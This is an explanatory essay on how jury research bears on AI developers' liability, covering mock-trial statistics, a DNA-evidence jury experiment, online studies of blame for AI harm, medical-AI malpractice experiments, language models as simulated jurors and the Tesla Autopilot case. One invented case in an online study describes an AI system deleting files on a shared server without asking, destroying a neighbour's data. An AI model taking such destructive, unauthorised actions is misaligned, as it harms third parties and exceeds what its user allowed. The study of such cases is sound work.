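Lawyers also find it hard to judge a case without favouring their own side. Knutson and colleagues report an experiment in which students played prosecutor or defence counsel and then predicted how a neutral judge would decide. The students who had played prosecutors were more likely to expect a conviction, even when the researchers offered them 100 euros to judge the case without bias. The staff of an AI developer may be no better at predicting how outsiders will see their safety evidence.

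The wording of a question can mislead lawyers too. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that lawyers assign higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. In one of their studies, lawyers read about a car accident, and each of four groups estimated the chance that the award would fall in a different range. The four ranges covered every possible award, so the estimates should have added up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 178 percent.

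Speckart argues that guessing costs clients far more than research does, because the error in a lawyer's guess is typically more than ten times the price of a mock trial. But Speckart measures that error by comparing proposed settlements with the mock trial's own estimate of what a jury would award, and so assumes that the estimate is right.

Consulting a second lawyer may be a cheaper way to improve a forecast than holding a mock trial. In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, Jacobson, Dobbs-Marsh and colleagues (2011) had pairs of law students and pairs of experienced trial lawyers estimate the verdicts of real juries. Their accuracy improved when they saw a partner's estimate, though they gave it too little weight, and the experienced lawyers gave it even less than the students did. Averaging more estimates improved accuracy further, but the first additional estimate helped most. A company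 deciding whether to pay for a mock trial should ask how much it would improve a forecast averaged from several lawyers with no stake in the case.

### What three panels can show

Speckart tells of an insurance company that turned down a proposal from Speckart's own firm and hired a cheaper service, which ran a mock trial for $10,000. All three mock juries found for the defence. The company went to trial and lost $18 million. Speckart blames the researchers' qualifications and says the same thing happened to a car manufacturer.

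The cheap mock trial may well have been a bad one, but even a perfect one could have given the same result. If the three panels behaved exactly like real juries, and real juries would find for the defence in only 37 percent of trials, all three panels would still favour the defence about 5 percent of the time, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Statisticians often treat 5 percent as the limit of what they will attribute to chance. By that standard, three defence verdicts out of three rule out only a true rate below about 37 percent, so the insurer could still have had a 63 percent chance of losing.

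Adding panels strengthens the evidence slowly. To show by the same standard that the defence would win at least 80 percent of the time, a company would need 14 panels in a row to find for it, or 168 jurors at 12 per panel. Knutson's "confirmatory" mock trials need only 36 jurors, which make three panels of 12, too few to confirm a win rate that high.

Small panels are much better at finding objections. Suppose one in ten people in the jury pool would object that the chatbot company tested its product on invented conversations instead of real ones. The chance that at least one of 36 mock jurors holds this objection is 1 − 0.9^36, or about 98 percent. The objection is worth finding because about 72 percent of real juries of 12 would also include someone who holds it. If only one person in a hundred holds an objection, the chance that someone who holds it is on the panel of 36 falls to about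 30 percent.

These figures assume that the 36 people are a random sample of the jury pool. They also give only the chance that someone holds the objection, and a juror who holds it may not say so in front of eleven strangers. The private questionnaires that jurors fill in before deliberating are therefore a better place to look for objections than the deliberations alone. The questionnaires also keep one talkative juror from making a rare complaint look common.

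The same 36 jurors give only a rough estimate of how common an objection is. If four of them raise it, the share of the jury pool who would raise it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent. A company that wants a better estimate can put the objection to a much larger sample, which is cheaper to do online. To predict verdicts from individual opinions, it would also need to know how juries combine their members' views. *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) takes this approach to criminal trials. It uses surveys to measure which verdict people in the jury pool prefer, then estimates the probability that a jury drawn from that pool would convict.

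## DNA statistics before deliberating mock juries

In late 2003, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, watched a filmed robbery trial that depended on DNA evidence, then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. Most of them understood the biology, but they did worse with the statistics. More of them accepted a misleading statement about the odds after deliberating than before. Notebooks and checklists helped a little, though far less than the jurors thought.

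### Two hairs and two experts

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, recruited people the court had summoned but did not need that day, so their participants were closer to a real jury pool than most mock jurors are. They adapted the trial from a Connecticut case, adding a defence expert and weakening the other evidence so that the jurors would have to deal with the DNA evidence.

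In the film, a masked man robs a bank and throws away a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood. The defendant has a scar like the robber's and has been showing off a roll of cash. An FBI analyst testifies that the hairs match his mitochondrial DNA. Laboratories use this short stretch of DNA, found outside the cell nucleus, when a sample is too small for the ordinary test. People inherit it only from their mothers, so maternal relatives share it, and unrelated people sometimes do too. A match can therefore narrow the field of suspects without identifying one person.

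The FBI analyst found no match among the 5,071 white people in the bureau's database. He added the defendant to the count, put the frequency at 1 in 5,072, and said the test excluded more than 99.98 percent of white people. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the test would not exclude about six of the 29,000 white men in the area.

The defence expert counted 57. One person's cells can carry slightly different versions of this DNA, a condition called heteroplasmy, so the FBI does not exclude a suspect over a single difference. Nine people in the database had DNA with one difference from the hairs. Including the defendant made it 10 in 5,072, or about 0.2 percent. The prosecutor replied that the defendant showed no sign of heteroplasmy, which was true but did not affect how many other men the test would fail to exclude.

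### What the jurors understood

The jurors answered eight factual questions before and after deliberating. On average they got 5.6 right before and 5.8 after. These scores are decent but not outstanding, since nearly all the questions were true-or-false and guessing every answer would have given about four.

A question about the defendant's half-brother gave better evidence that jurors understood mitochondrial DNA. The defendant mentioned a half-brother in town with the same father but a different mother. Nobody in the film explained that such a man would not be expected to share the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, but 90 percent of the jurors answered correctly after deliberating. The transcripts in *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) show jurors explaining the point to one another and dismissing the half-brother as a red herring.

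Jurors with more education and more science courses scored higher, and those with reservations about science scored lower. Jurors who understood more were also more convinced that the defendant was the robber. Those who could say nothing correct about mitochondrial DNA put the chance at 55 percent on average, while those who made at least two correct statements put it at 74 percent. Hans and colleagues caution that better-educated jurors may simply favour the prosecution. So a developer that explains its tests more clearly may not persuade more people, especially if the tests are weak.

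### Two ways to misread a match

Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, looked at two common errors. One of them, the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that an innocent man would match with the chance that a man who matches is innocent. On the defence expert's figures, an innocent local man had about a 0.2 percent chance of matching. But if the DNA were the only evidence, the defendant would be one of 57 equally likely candidates, and the chance that the hairs came from someone else would be about 98 percent.

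The relevance fallacy, also called the defence attorney's fallacy, treats the match as worthless because other men would match too. The test reduced the number of possible sources from 29,000 men to 57, which multiplies the odds that the hairs are the defendant's by about 500. A juror who thought the odds were even based on the scar and the cash should now put them at about 500 to 1, or 99.8 percent, provided the laboratory made no mistake.

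Before deliberating, 48 percent of the jurors agreed that the DNA evidence showed "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime. Forty percent agreed with the defence lawyer's argument that the evidence was completely irrelevant because the hairs could have come from many other people. After deliberation, the share who correctly rejected the 1 percent statement fell from 43 to 32 percent. The share who rejected the irrelevance argument stayed at 51 percent.

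The 48 percent figure overstates how many jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy. A juror who started from even odds and accepted a 1 percent chance of a random match would be right to end up at about 1 percent. To correct for this, Kaye and colleagues compared two groups. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99 percent of people, 55 percent agreed with the 1 percent statement. Among those who rejected the 99 percent figure, and so had no such number to invert, 39 percent still agreed with the statement. The difference of 16 percentage points is their rough estimate of the fallacy's true rate, though they admit that it depends on a very uncertain assumption. The change after deliberation is just as hard to interpret, because the jurors' average estimate of the chance of guilt also rose, from 69 to 75 percent.

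Few jurors argued that the match was worthless. More often they said that the other possible men left a reasonable doubt, which is a fair argument. In 36 of the 60 juries, someone combined the DNA with the rest of the evidence. One juror started from the 57 men, went through the scar, the build, the cash and the sweatshirt, and concluded, "You can't string that many coincidences together without coming to a conclusion of guilt." Of these 36 juries, 44 percent convicted, compared with 17 percent of the others, although jurors who already favoured conviction may have been most likely to make the argument.

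In all, 20 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree. Before deliberating, 48 percent of the jurors had leaned towards guilty and 34 percent towards not guilty. Anyone forecasting the verdicts from the questionnaires alone would probably have expected more convictions than acquittals.

### Notebooks, checklists and questions

The researchers gave ten juries no aids and let another ten only take notes. Another 30 could take notes and use one other aid: written questions to the experts, a step-by-step checklist of the DNA issues, or a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses. The last ten had all of these aids.

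| Aids | Score out of 8 before deliberation | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

None of the groups did significantly better than the juries with no aids. After deliberation, the juries with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids did beat the juries that could only take notes. But the notes-only group was the one group whose score fell, which makes the others look better. Even the largest gap between juries with and without aids was small, at 0.37 of a question. Dann and colleagues conclude that the benefits may be modest, and suggest that notebooks and checklists did better because they gave jurors expert guidance, while notes and questions depended on the jurors' initiative. They add that memory aids might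 matter more in a trial that lasts weeks than in a 70-minute film.

The jurors were much more enthusiastic about the aids. Ninety percent of those with notebooks called them at least somewhat helpful. In the checklist groups, 86 percent said they had reviewed the checklist, but only two of those 20 juries tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. A company that rehearses its evidence should therefore test what people understood, because asking them whether a slide or glossary helped will make almost any aid look good.

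The written questions were more useful to the researchers than to the jurors. The 160 jurors who could ask questions submitted only 49, and ten of those were about the FBI's database. If a fifth of mock jurors' questions about a chatbot test were about where the test conversations came from, the company would know which part of its evidence to explain better or improve.

### Scientific experts in civil trials

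A lawsuit over a chatbot would be a civil case, probably with experts on both sides who disagree about more than one number. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) uses the litigation over the weed killer Roundup as an example. The plaintiffs say Roundup caused their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, and that its maker, Monsanto, failed to warn them. Juries have heard about rodent experiments, studies comparing people with and without the disease, and meta-analyses, some of which Monsanto sponsored. Some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for Monsanto.

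The juries could have split even if they all understood the science. After one plaintiff won, the judge wrote that there was "credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate". A civil jury only has to decide whether the product more likely than not caused one person's illness, and two careful juries can reach different verdicts on a close question.

The best evidence on how real jurors treat experts comes from the Arizona research programme that gained access to civil deliberations. In 50 trials, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Fewer than 6 percent were about the expert's credentials or experience, and a third were about causation. The jurors were apparently trying to understand the testimony instead of trusting whoever had the best qualifications.

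When juries go wrong, the lawyers are sometimes to blame. Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, reviewed 13 complex jury trials and found 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In an asbestos case with several plaintiffs, the plaintiffs' expert testified that their lung disease was progressive, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The defence had not called anyone to explain that the disease varies from person to person. A mock trial might well have exposed that gap, because the mock jurors would probably have made the same assumption.

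An opposing expert does not always help jurors tell good science from bad. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors a case summary with either sound or poor expert testimony, and some also heard an expert for the other side. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of both kinds of testimony. Other experiments show that the effect depends on what the opposing expert says. In a fingerprint experiment, an expert who said the print was too poor to judge neutralised the prosecution's evidence, while one who discussed methods and error rates had less effect. An opposing expert could therefore discredit a developer's test even if it is sound, and the developer will not discover this risk by rehearsing with only its own expert.

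### One failure rate in three forms

The invented company's chatbot failed in 5 of 1,000 test conversations. The company could tell a jury that the chatbot failed 0.5 percent of the time, that it failed 5 times in 1,000, or that it would fail 5,000 times in a million conversations. The rate is the same, but people may react differently.

The Delaware experiment cannot show which way of presenting a DNA match works best, because every jury heard the match as a percentage, a fraction and a number of local men. Other DNA research suggests that the presentation matters, and that a match seems rarer when stated as a probability than as a count of people. According to Hans, people are more impressed by a 0.001 chance of a random match than by a 1 in 1,000 chance. Kaye and colleagues say that a match is also less persuasive when the defence draws attention to the other people who might share the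 DNA.

Counts can also prevent errors. In earlier experiments on matching hairs, 22 percent of participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy when told of a 2 percent chance of a match if the defendant was innocent. Only 5 percent did so when told that 2 percent of people have such hair, which is about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to a chatbot is an inference. If it holds, 0.5 percent will sound best for the company and 5,000 failures will sound worst, because jurors will picture 5,000 people the chatbot failed. The analogy is loose, however, because 64 percent of the Delaware jurors rated DNA evidence in general as extremely reliable before the film, and few people are likely to rate a company's tests of its own product that highly.

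The 5,000 is also a projection from the 5 observed failures. An honest presentation would give the 5 in 1,000 first, then the projection with its margin of error.

Jurors could make a version of the prosecutor's fallacy here too. They might take a 0.5 percent failure rate to mean there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the chatbot mishandled the harmed user's conversation. But people who come to harm are not a random sample of users. Suppose harm follows 1 in 1,000 mishandled conversations and 1 in 20,000 well-handled ones. In a million conversations, about 5 people would come to harm after a mishandled conversation and about 50 after a well-handled one, so the chatbot would have mishandled about 9 percent of the conversations that ended in harm.

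The opposite mistake would be to dismiss the test because 5,000 failures would remain. If the previous version had failed 50 times in 1,000, the test would be good evidence of an improvement.

### What a rehearsal could measure

A company could give the three forms to different groups and ask each group the same factual questions, such as how many failures the test predicts in a million conversations, or whether 0.5 percent is the chance that the chatbot mishandled a particular user's conversation. It should ask before and after deliberation, since the Delaware jurors improved on the biology but did worse on the 1 percent statement. It should also collect the answers privately, since jurors may not voice their doubts to the group. About a quarter of the Delaware jurors thought it at least somewhat likely that the DNA was contaminated, although the defence never argued this and the subject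 rarely came up in their deliberations.

Three panels of 12 are too few for this comparison. If 40 percent of people misread one form and 20 percent misread another, the company would need about 80 people per form to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if people deliberated before answering, because jurors on the same panel influence one another's answers.

Even a large rehearsal would not show whether the test was valid. Some of the Delaware jurors doubted the FBI's database. One said that 5,000 people were nothing compared with the population of the United States, and another wondered whether all the samples came from San Francisco. The complaint about size has some merit, because even if the database were a random sample, finding no match among 5,071 people would be consistent with a true frequency of up to about 0.06 percent, or 17 local men instead of six.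 But no calculation on the database could answer the question about San Francisco. Someone would have to collect DNA from people in the area, just as the chatbot company or an outside expert would have to compare its test conversations with real ones.

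## Online mock jurors and harm caused by AI

In an online experiment from November 2026, 36 percent of mock jurors put some of the blame for an accident on the AI system. A court cannot make an AI system pay, and when the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, jurors often shifted part of its share to the victim or the user. The jurors saw no evidence of how the company had tested its system. Experiments with medical AI suggest that such evidence can change many people's verdicts, but measuring a modest change takes nearly 400 people for each version of a case. Language models can play jurors far more cheaply, but no one has yet shown that they decide as people do.

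### Four accidents and a calculator

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and first had to pass a short course on negligence. An act counted as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, so those who finished were probably better at following legal instructions than the average juror.

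Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system called GenAIZ and the company behind it, Z Inc.

- A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, including GenAIZ. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who pays a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened.
- A man with a kidney condition follows a diet from GenAIZ, ignores its warning to see a doctor first, and also fasts because a friend suggested it. The fasting puts him in hospital.
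- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ for feedback. Z Inc. trains the system on it, strangers get the system to reproduce long passages, and the publisher cancels the book.
- A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website. It deletes files from the shared server without asking, and most of them belong to a neighbour's shop.

In Phase 1, the participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and in Phase 2 the participants divided the fault among the other three. Before Phase 3, they learned legal rules that turn percentages into money. They then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

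Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked novel in Phase 1 but diverged in Phase 2. The last column shows what Z Inc. would owe if each defendant paid only its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Phase 2, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| Phase 2, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
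| Phase 2, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

The first participant gave the AI system's 15 points to the company. The second kept the other three parties in the same proportions as before, so their shares rose from 10, 40 and 35 to about 12, 47 and 41. The third lowered the company's share by ten points and raised the shares of both the victim and the user.

The rules in Phase 3 can make small differences in fault expensive. Under one rule, a company with at least 51 percent of the fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed, including the user's part. Z Inc. would then owe up to $90,000 by the first participant's percentages and $47,000 by the second's, if both participants kept them. Under another rule, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so the author would get no money from any of the three.

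### Where the AI system's share went

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 blamed the AI system in at least one case. Participants gave it some of the blame in about a quarter of all judgments. They blamed it more often when it had caused the harm, in 40 percent of judgments about the novel and 37 percent about the deleted files, compared with 16 percent for the kidnapping scam and 10 percent for the diet.

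Some of these jurors treated the system almost as an independent person. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave it 35 percent but pointed out that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who credited AI with planning or feelings were hardly more likely than others to blame it.

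Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should take the whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court added the two. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments, or 73 percent. It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

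Under the second measure, removing the AI system should leave everyone else's proportions unchanged, as it did for the second participant. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

Even the 27 percent may include people who changed their minds. The third participant cut the company's share from 40 to 30 percent, which redistributing the AI system's 15 points cannot explain. No participant could blame the AI system in Phase 2, so there was no control group to show how much answers would have changed anyway. A real jury would never see the AI system on its verdict form, so a company preparing for trial should pay more attention to the Phase 2 percentages than to either measure of leakage.

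The researchers expected some jurors to change their findings after learning the rules in Phase 3, to get the victim more money. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold of the rule the participant had just learned, and one of those changes was to the victim's disadvantage. In the comparison group, where participants did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 judgments crossed them. Across all the rules, the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points.

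One participant who crossed the threshold lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to recover some money, and repeated their earlier reasons almost word for word. Another raised Z Inc.'s share from 10 to exactly 51 percent, based on an assumption found nowhere in the case, that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that lawmakers could let victims collect the full sum from any careless AI company or user, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to make this happen. The evidence that jurors would not do this is weak. For the 51 percent rule alone, the true effect could plausibly range from a small decrease to a rise of 15 points. The researchers also did not say whether the user in each case could afford to pay, and jurors would mainly want to shift fault onto the company when the user could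 not.

### What the jurors did not see

The experiment could give AI companies some reassurance. In the groups for which the researchers give figures, participants assigned Z Inc. no fault in 49 of 54 judgments about the diet and 44 of 52 about the kidnapping scam. They generally did not blame the company just because its product was involved. But they had been told that nothing linked GenAIZ to the recording the scammer used, and that a doctor had testified the diet was safe. In a real trial, the two sides would probably dispute facts like these.

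None of the four cases mentions a test, a failure rate, an outside review or a safety case. The closest thing is the warning to see a doctor, but the experiment cannot show how much that warning helped the company, because the diet had not caused the injury. In the case of the deleted files, participants read that Z Inc. "could have easily built" a feature to ask for consent before deleting anything. At trial, engineers would testify about how easy it would have been to build, and the other side's lawyer would cross-examine them.

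Nobody argued for either side, and the participants never met. Another juror might have talked someone out of blaming a machine, or a good lawyer might have persuaded all the participants that the victim was careless. The researchers also reminded participants of their earlier answers at each phase, which prevented memory errors but may have discouraged people from changing their minds.

A developer can therefore learn something from the experiment about whom people blame when the facts are settled, but not whether 995 successes in 1,000 test conversations would change whom they blame.

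### Doctors who overrule the AI

Researchers have tested something closer to safety evidence in medical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50 percent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

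When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the researchers told one group the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are mistaken. Support for the patient fell from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right until told otherwise. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a trade-press report, adds that telling participants the AI's error rates also softened their judgments of radiologists who had overruled it.

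A single statistic about an AI system's reliability can change the minds of about one juror in six. In this experiment it helped the doctor, who was the only defendant. If the patient had also sued the company that made the AI, the same statistic might have led jurors to move some of the fault from the doctor to the company. A developer that expects to be sued alongside its customers should test how mock jurors respond to its error rates when all of them are defendants.

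The same team then changed how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 people (75 percent) found against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53 percent) found against the one who read it twice.

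The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors may still have been right to give some credit for it, since the legal test is whether the doctor took reasonable care. But a developer could easily learn the wrong lesson and add a review step to its safety process because it might impress a jury, whether or not it catches any failures. Only the company's own records can show whether the step catches any.

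People other than jurors also judge evidence about AI. In German malpractice cases, court-appointed medical experts have the most influence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave the same story to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. A cancer patient comes to harm after a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice about the chemotherapy dose. The advice is either the standard dose or a different one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

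The Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found the same pattern in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which tested the story on 2,000 American adults. The German physicians also rated the doctor lower for rejecting standard advice, giving an average of 5.31 for rejecting it and 6.03 for accepting it. Overall, they were more lenient than the American public by about two thirds of a point.

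If this holds for other evidence, lay mock jurors could help a developer see which version of an argument experts will prefer, but not how many experts will accept it. But one story about chemotherapy is weak evidence for this. The physicians were also judging a fellow physician, and experts who examine an AI developer may not feel the same sympathy.

The study also shows that an online experiment can lose many of its participants. The researchers analysed 1,202 of the 2,291 Americans who took part, because the others did not finish or failed attention checks. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and people's views of AI may have changed since then.

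### Hundreds of jurors instead of a dozen

In all the medical studies, researchers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a case and compared their answers. Chao, Robertson and Yokum, in *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, want trial lawyers to use this method instead of small focus groups to shape strategy and predict results. They have a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with Hugo Analytics and run such experiments for lawyers, but part of their argument is hard to dispute.

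They object to focus groups partly because the samples are tiny and members tend to conform. Their best point is that people often do not know why they decided as they did. In one of their experiments, about 1,000 mock jurors judged the same malpractice case, and half first read an article that was highly prejudicial to the doctor. Nine in ten said it would not affect their verdict, but those who had read it were more than twice as likely to find for the patient. A moderator who asked a focus group about the article would have concluded that it was harmless. The participants who moved a percentage just past a legal threshold and gave some other reason, or none, may not have known why they did so either.

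In the method they recommend, lawyers record a presentation of each side, often about 15 minutes long. A narrator reads the judge's instructions, and people recruited online each see one version and give a verdict. If the versions differ in only one respect and the groups are large, a clear difference in verdicts must come from that change.

How large the groups should be depends on the size of the difference. Suppose 50 percent of people accept a company's safety evidence in its present form, and the company hopes that a new explanation will raise this to 60 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5 percent risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of people needed for each version is

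n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 388

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance, and 0.55 is the average of the two acceptance rates. The company would need 776 people in all. Nguyen and colleagues paid each participant $10. At that rate, plus Prolific's fee of a third, the study would cost about $10,000.

Chao and colleagues generally recommend "over a hundred" people per version. With 100, the company would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent. Groups of that size are enough to detect large effects. About 75 people per version would usually be enough to detect the 22-point difference between one reading of a scan and two.

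The method's weakness is that people decide alone, and the Delaware DNA experiment showed that individual leanings can be a poor guide to what juries decide. To detect the same ten-point rise in the verdicts of deliberating juries, a company would need 388 twelve-person juries, or 4,656 people, for each version. Few companies would pay for that. They could instead run the large experiment without deliberation, then watch a few panels deliberate to see whether people argue in ways the company didn't expect.

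Large samples do not make every figure precise, either. Chao and colleagues give an example in which 324 of 800 jurors find a defendant liable and award an average of $1.42 million. They multiply the liability rate by the average award to value the case at $575,100. But their 95 percent interval for the average award runs from $450,000 to $3.7 million, so the case could be worth from about $180,000 to $1.5 million, before accounting for uncertainty about liability.

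A randomised experiment also tests only the differences someone thought to include. If nobody at the company has wondered whether its test conversations resemble real ones, that question won't appear in any version of the case. Small panels are better at finding such objections, and a large experiment can then measure whether a better explanation or a better test answers them.

### Language models as jurors

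Some online jurors are already getting help from AI. Nguyen and colleagues banned AI but still rejected nine of the 212 people who finished because they showed signs of using it. Lawyers have started to replace jurors altogether by giving a language model a juror's biography and asking it for a verdict.

The largest test of this is JuryBench, from Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026). GPT-5.4 wrote 500 criminal cases meant to be close calls, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, and each defendant makes a statement to the jury. GPT-5.4 also wrote biographies for 12 jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Wu then had 20 models play these jurors and choose a verdict with and without the defendant's statement, which produced 432,000 decisions.

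With most models, the statement left the verdict unchanged about 70 to 80 percent of the time. But 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average after reading it, sometimes because they treated remorse as an admission of guilt. The simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited their politics, and conservative jurors were harsher overall. Wu points out that research on human jurors has found similar patterns.

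The direct comparison with people used only twelve Americans without legal training, who judged 25 of the cases. Like most of the models, they became harsher on average after reading the statement, by 0.29 points on a 15-point severity scale. But on the same cases, the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. A lawyer who consulted Gemini 3 Flash would have expected the statements to help, while one who consulted Qwen3 would have expected them to do three times as much damage as they did with people.

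The comparison covered changes in severity, so it cannot show whether the models and the people convicted the same defendants. It also could not test the findings about politics, because nearly all the human participants placed themselves near the centre. The cases were invented, so there were no real verdicts to check against. The simulated jurors also did not deliberate.

Other studies give more reason for doubt. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, found that versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to match how real jurors interpret evidence in cases with redacted confessions. They suggest that the models may have been following scripts about how people of a certain identity think, or hidden instructions from their developers. *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes a 2025 study of commercial AI jurors in two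 cases. The AI products' predictions differed widely from human decisions and from one another, and the same product did not always give the same prediction.

Sun, Zappala and colleagues, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, repeated a 2023 mock jury experiment with three models in place of people. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models showed many of the same biases as people but were more consistent and slower to convict. That consistency is a defect in a rehearsal because real jurors disagree a great deal. A company that tests its case on jurors who disagree less will underestimate the risk of an unexpectedly bad verdict.

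At a public mock trial in October 2025, UNC School of Law had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberate for several rounds on a robbery case modelled on a real one. They acquitted unanimously, but the judge in the real case had convicted. One case cannot show who was right, and a human jury might have disagreed with the judge too.

Most of these studies used models well behind the best available in December 2026. Newer models may imitate jurors better, and training them on real people's decisions, as Harrington and Stillwell propose, might help. But before relying on these models, a company would need to test them against human decisions that were not in their training data.

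A developer also has reason for caution because a simulated panel may share its blind spots. In JuryBench, GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and the jurors and was also one of the 20 models that played the jurors. Suppose the chatbot company likewise uses its own model to write the 1,000 test conversations, grade the answers and play the jury. If the model is wrong about how people in distress write, it will produce unrealistic conversations, miss the problem when grading them, and find nothing to object to as a juror. Using 388 simulated jurors would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that all the jurors share.

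Using another developer's model might help somewhat, although models learn from much of the same text. The safest use for simulated jurors is probably to suggest objections before any human jurors arrive. Reading a bad suggestion takes only a few minutes, and the company can include the good ones in the experiment with real people. If a simulated panel raises no objections, the company should not conclude that there are none.

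## Two real verdicts on software design: Tesla and Meta

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash, even though it put two thirds of the fault on the driver. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. Tesla had blamed the driver, while Meta and Google had pointed to the woman's home life. Mock jurors could have tested both defences beforehand, but not their reaction to crash data that Tesla said it did not have, or to internal documents that a company's lawyers left out of the rehearsal.

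### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was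 seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. But the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it did not sound a warning or brake. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed McGee to use it on this road. He had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got Autopilot working again by pulling over, shifting into park and driving on.

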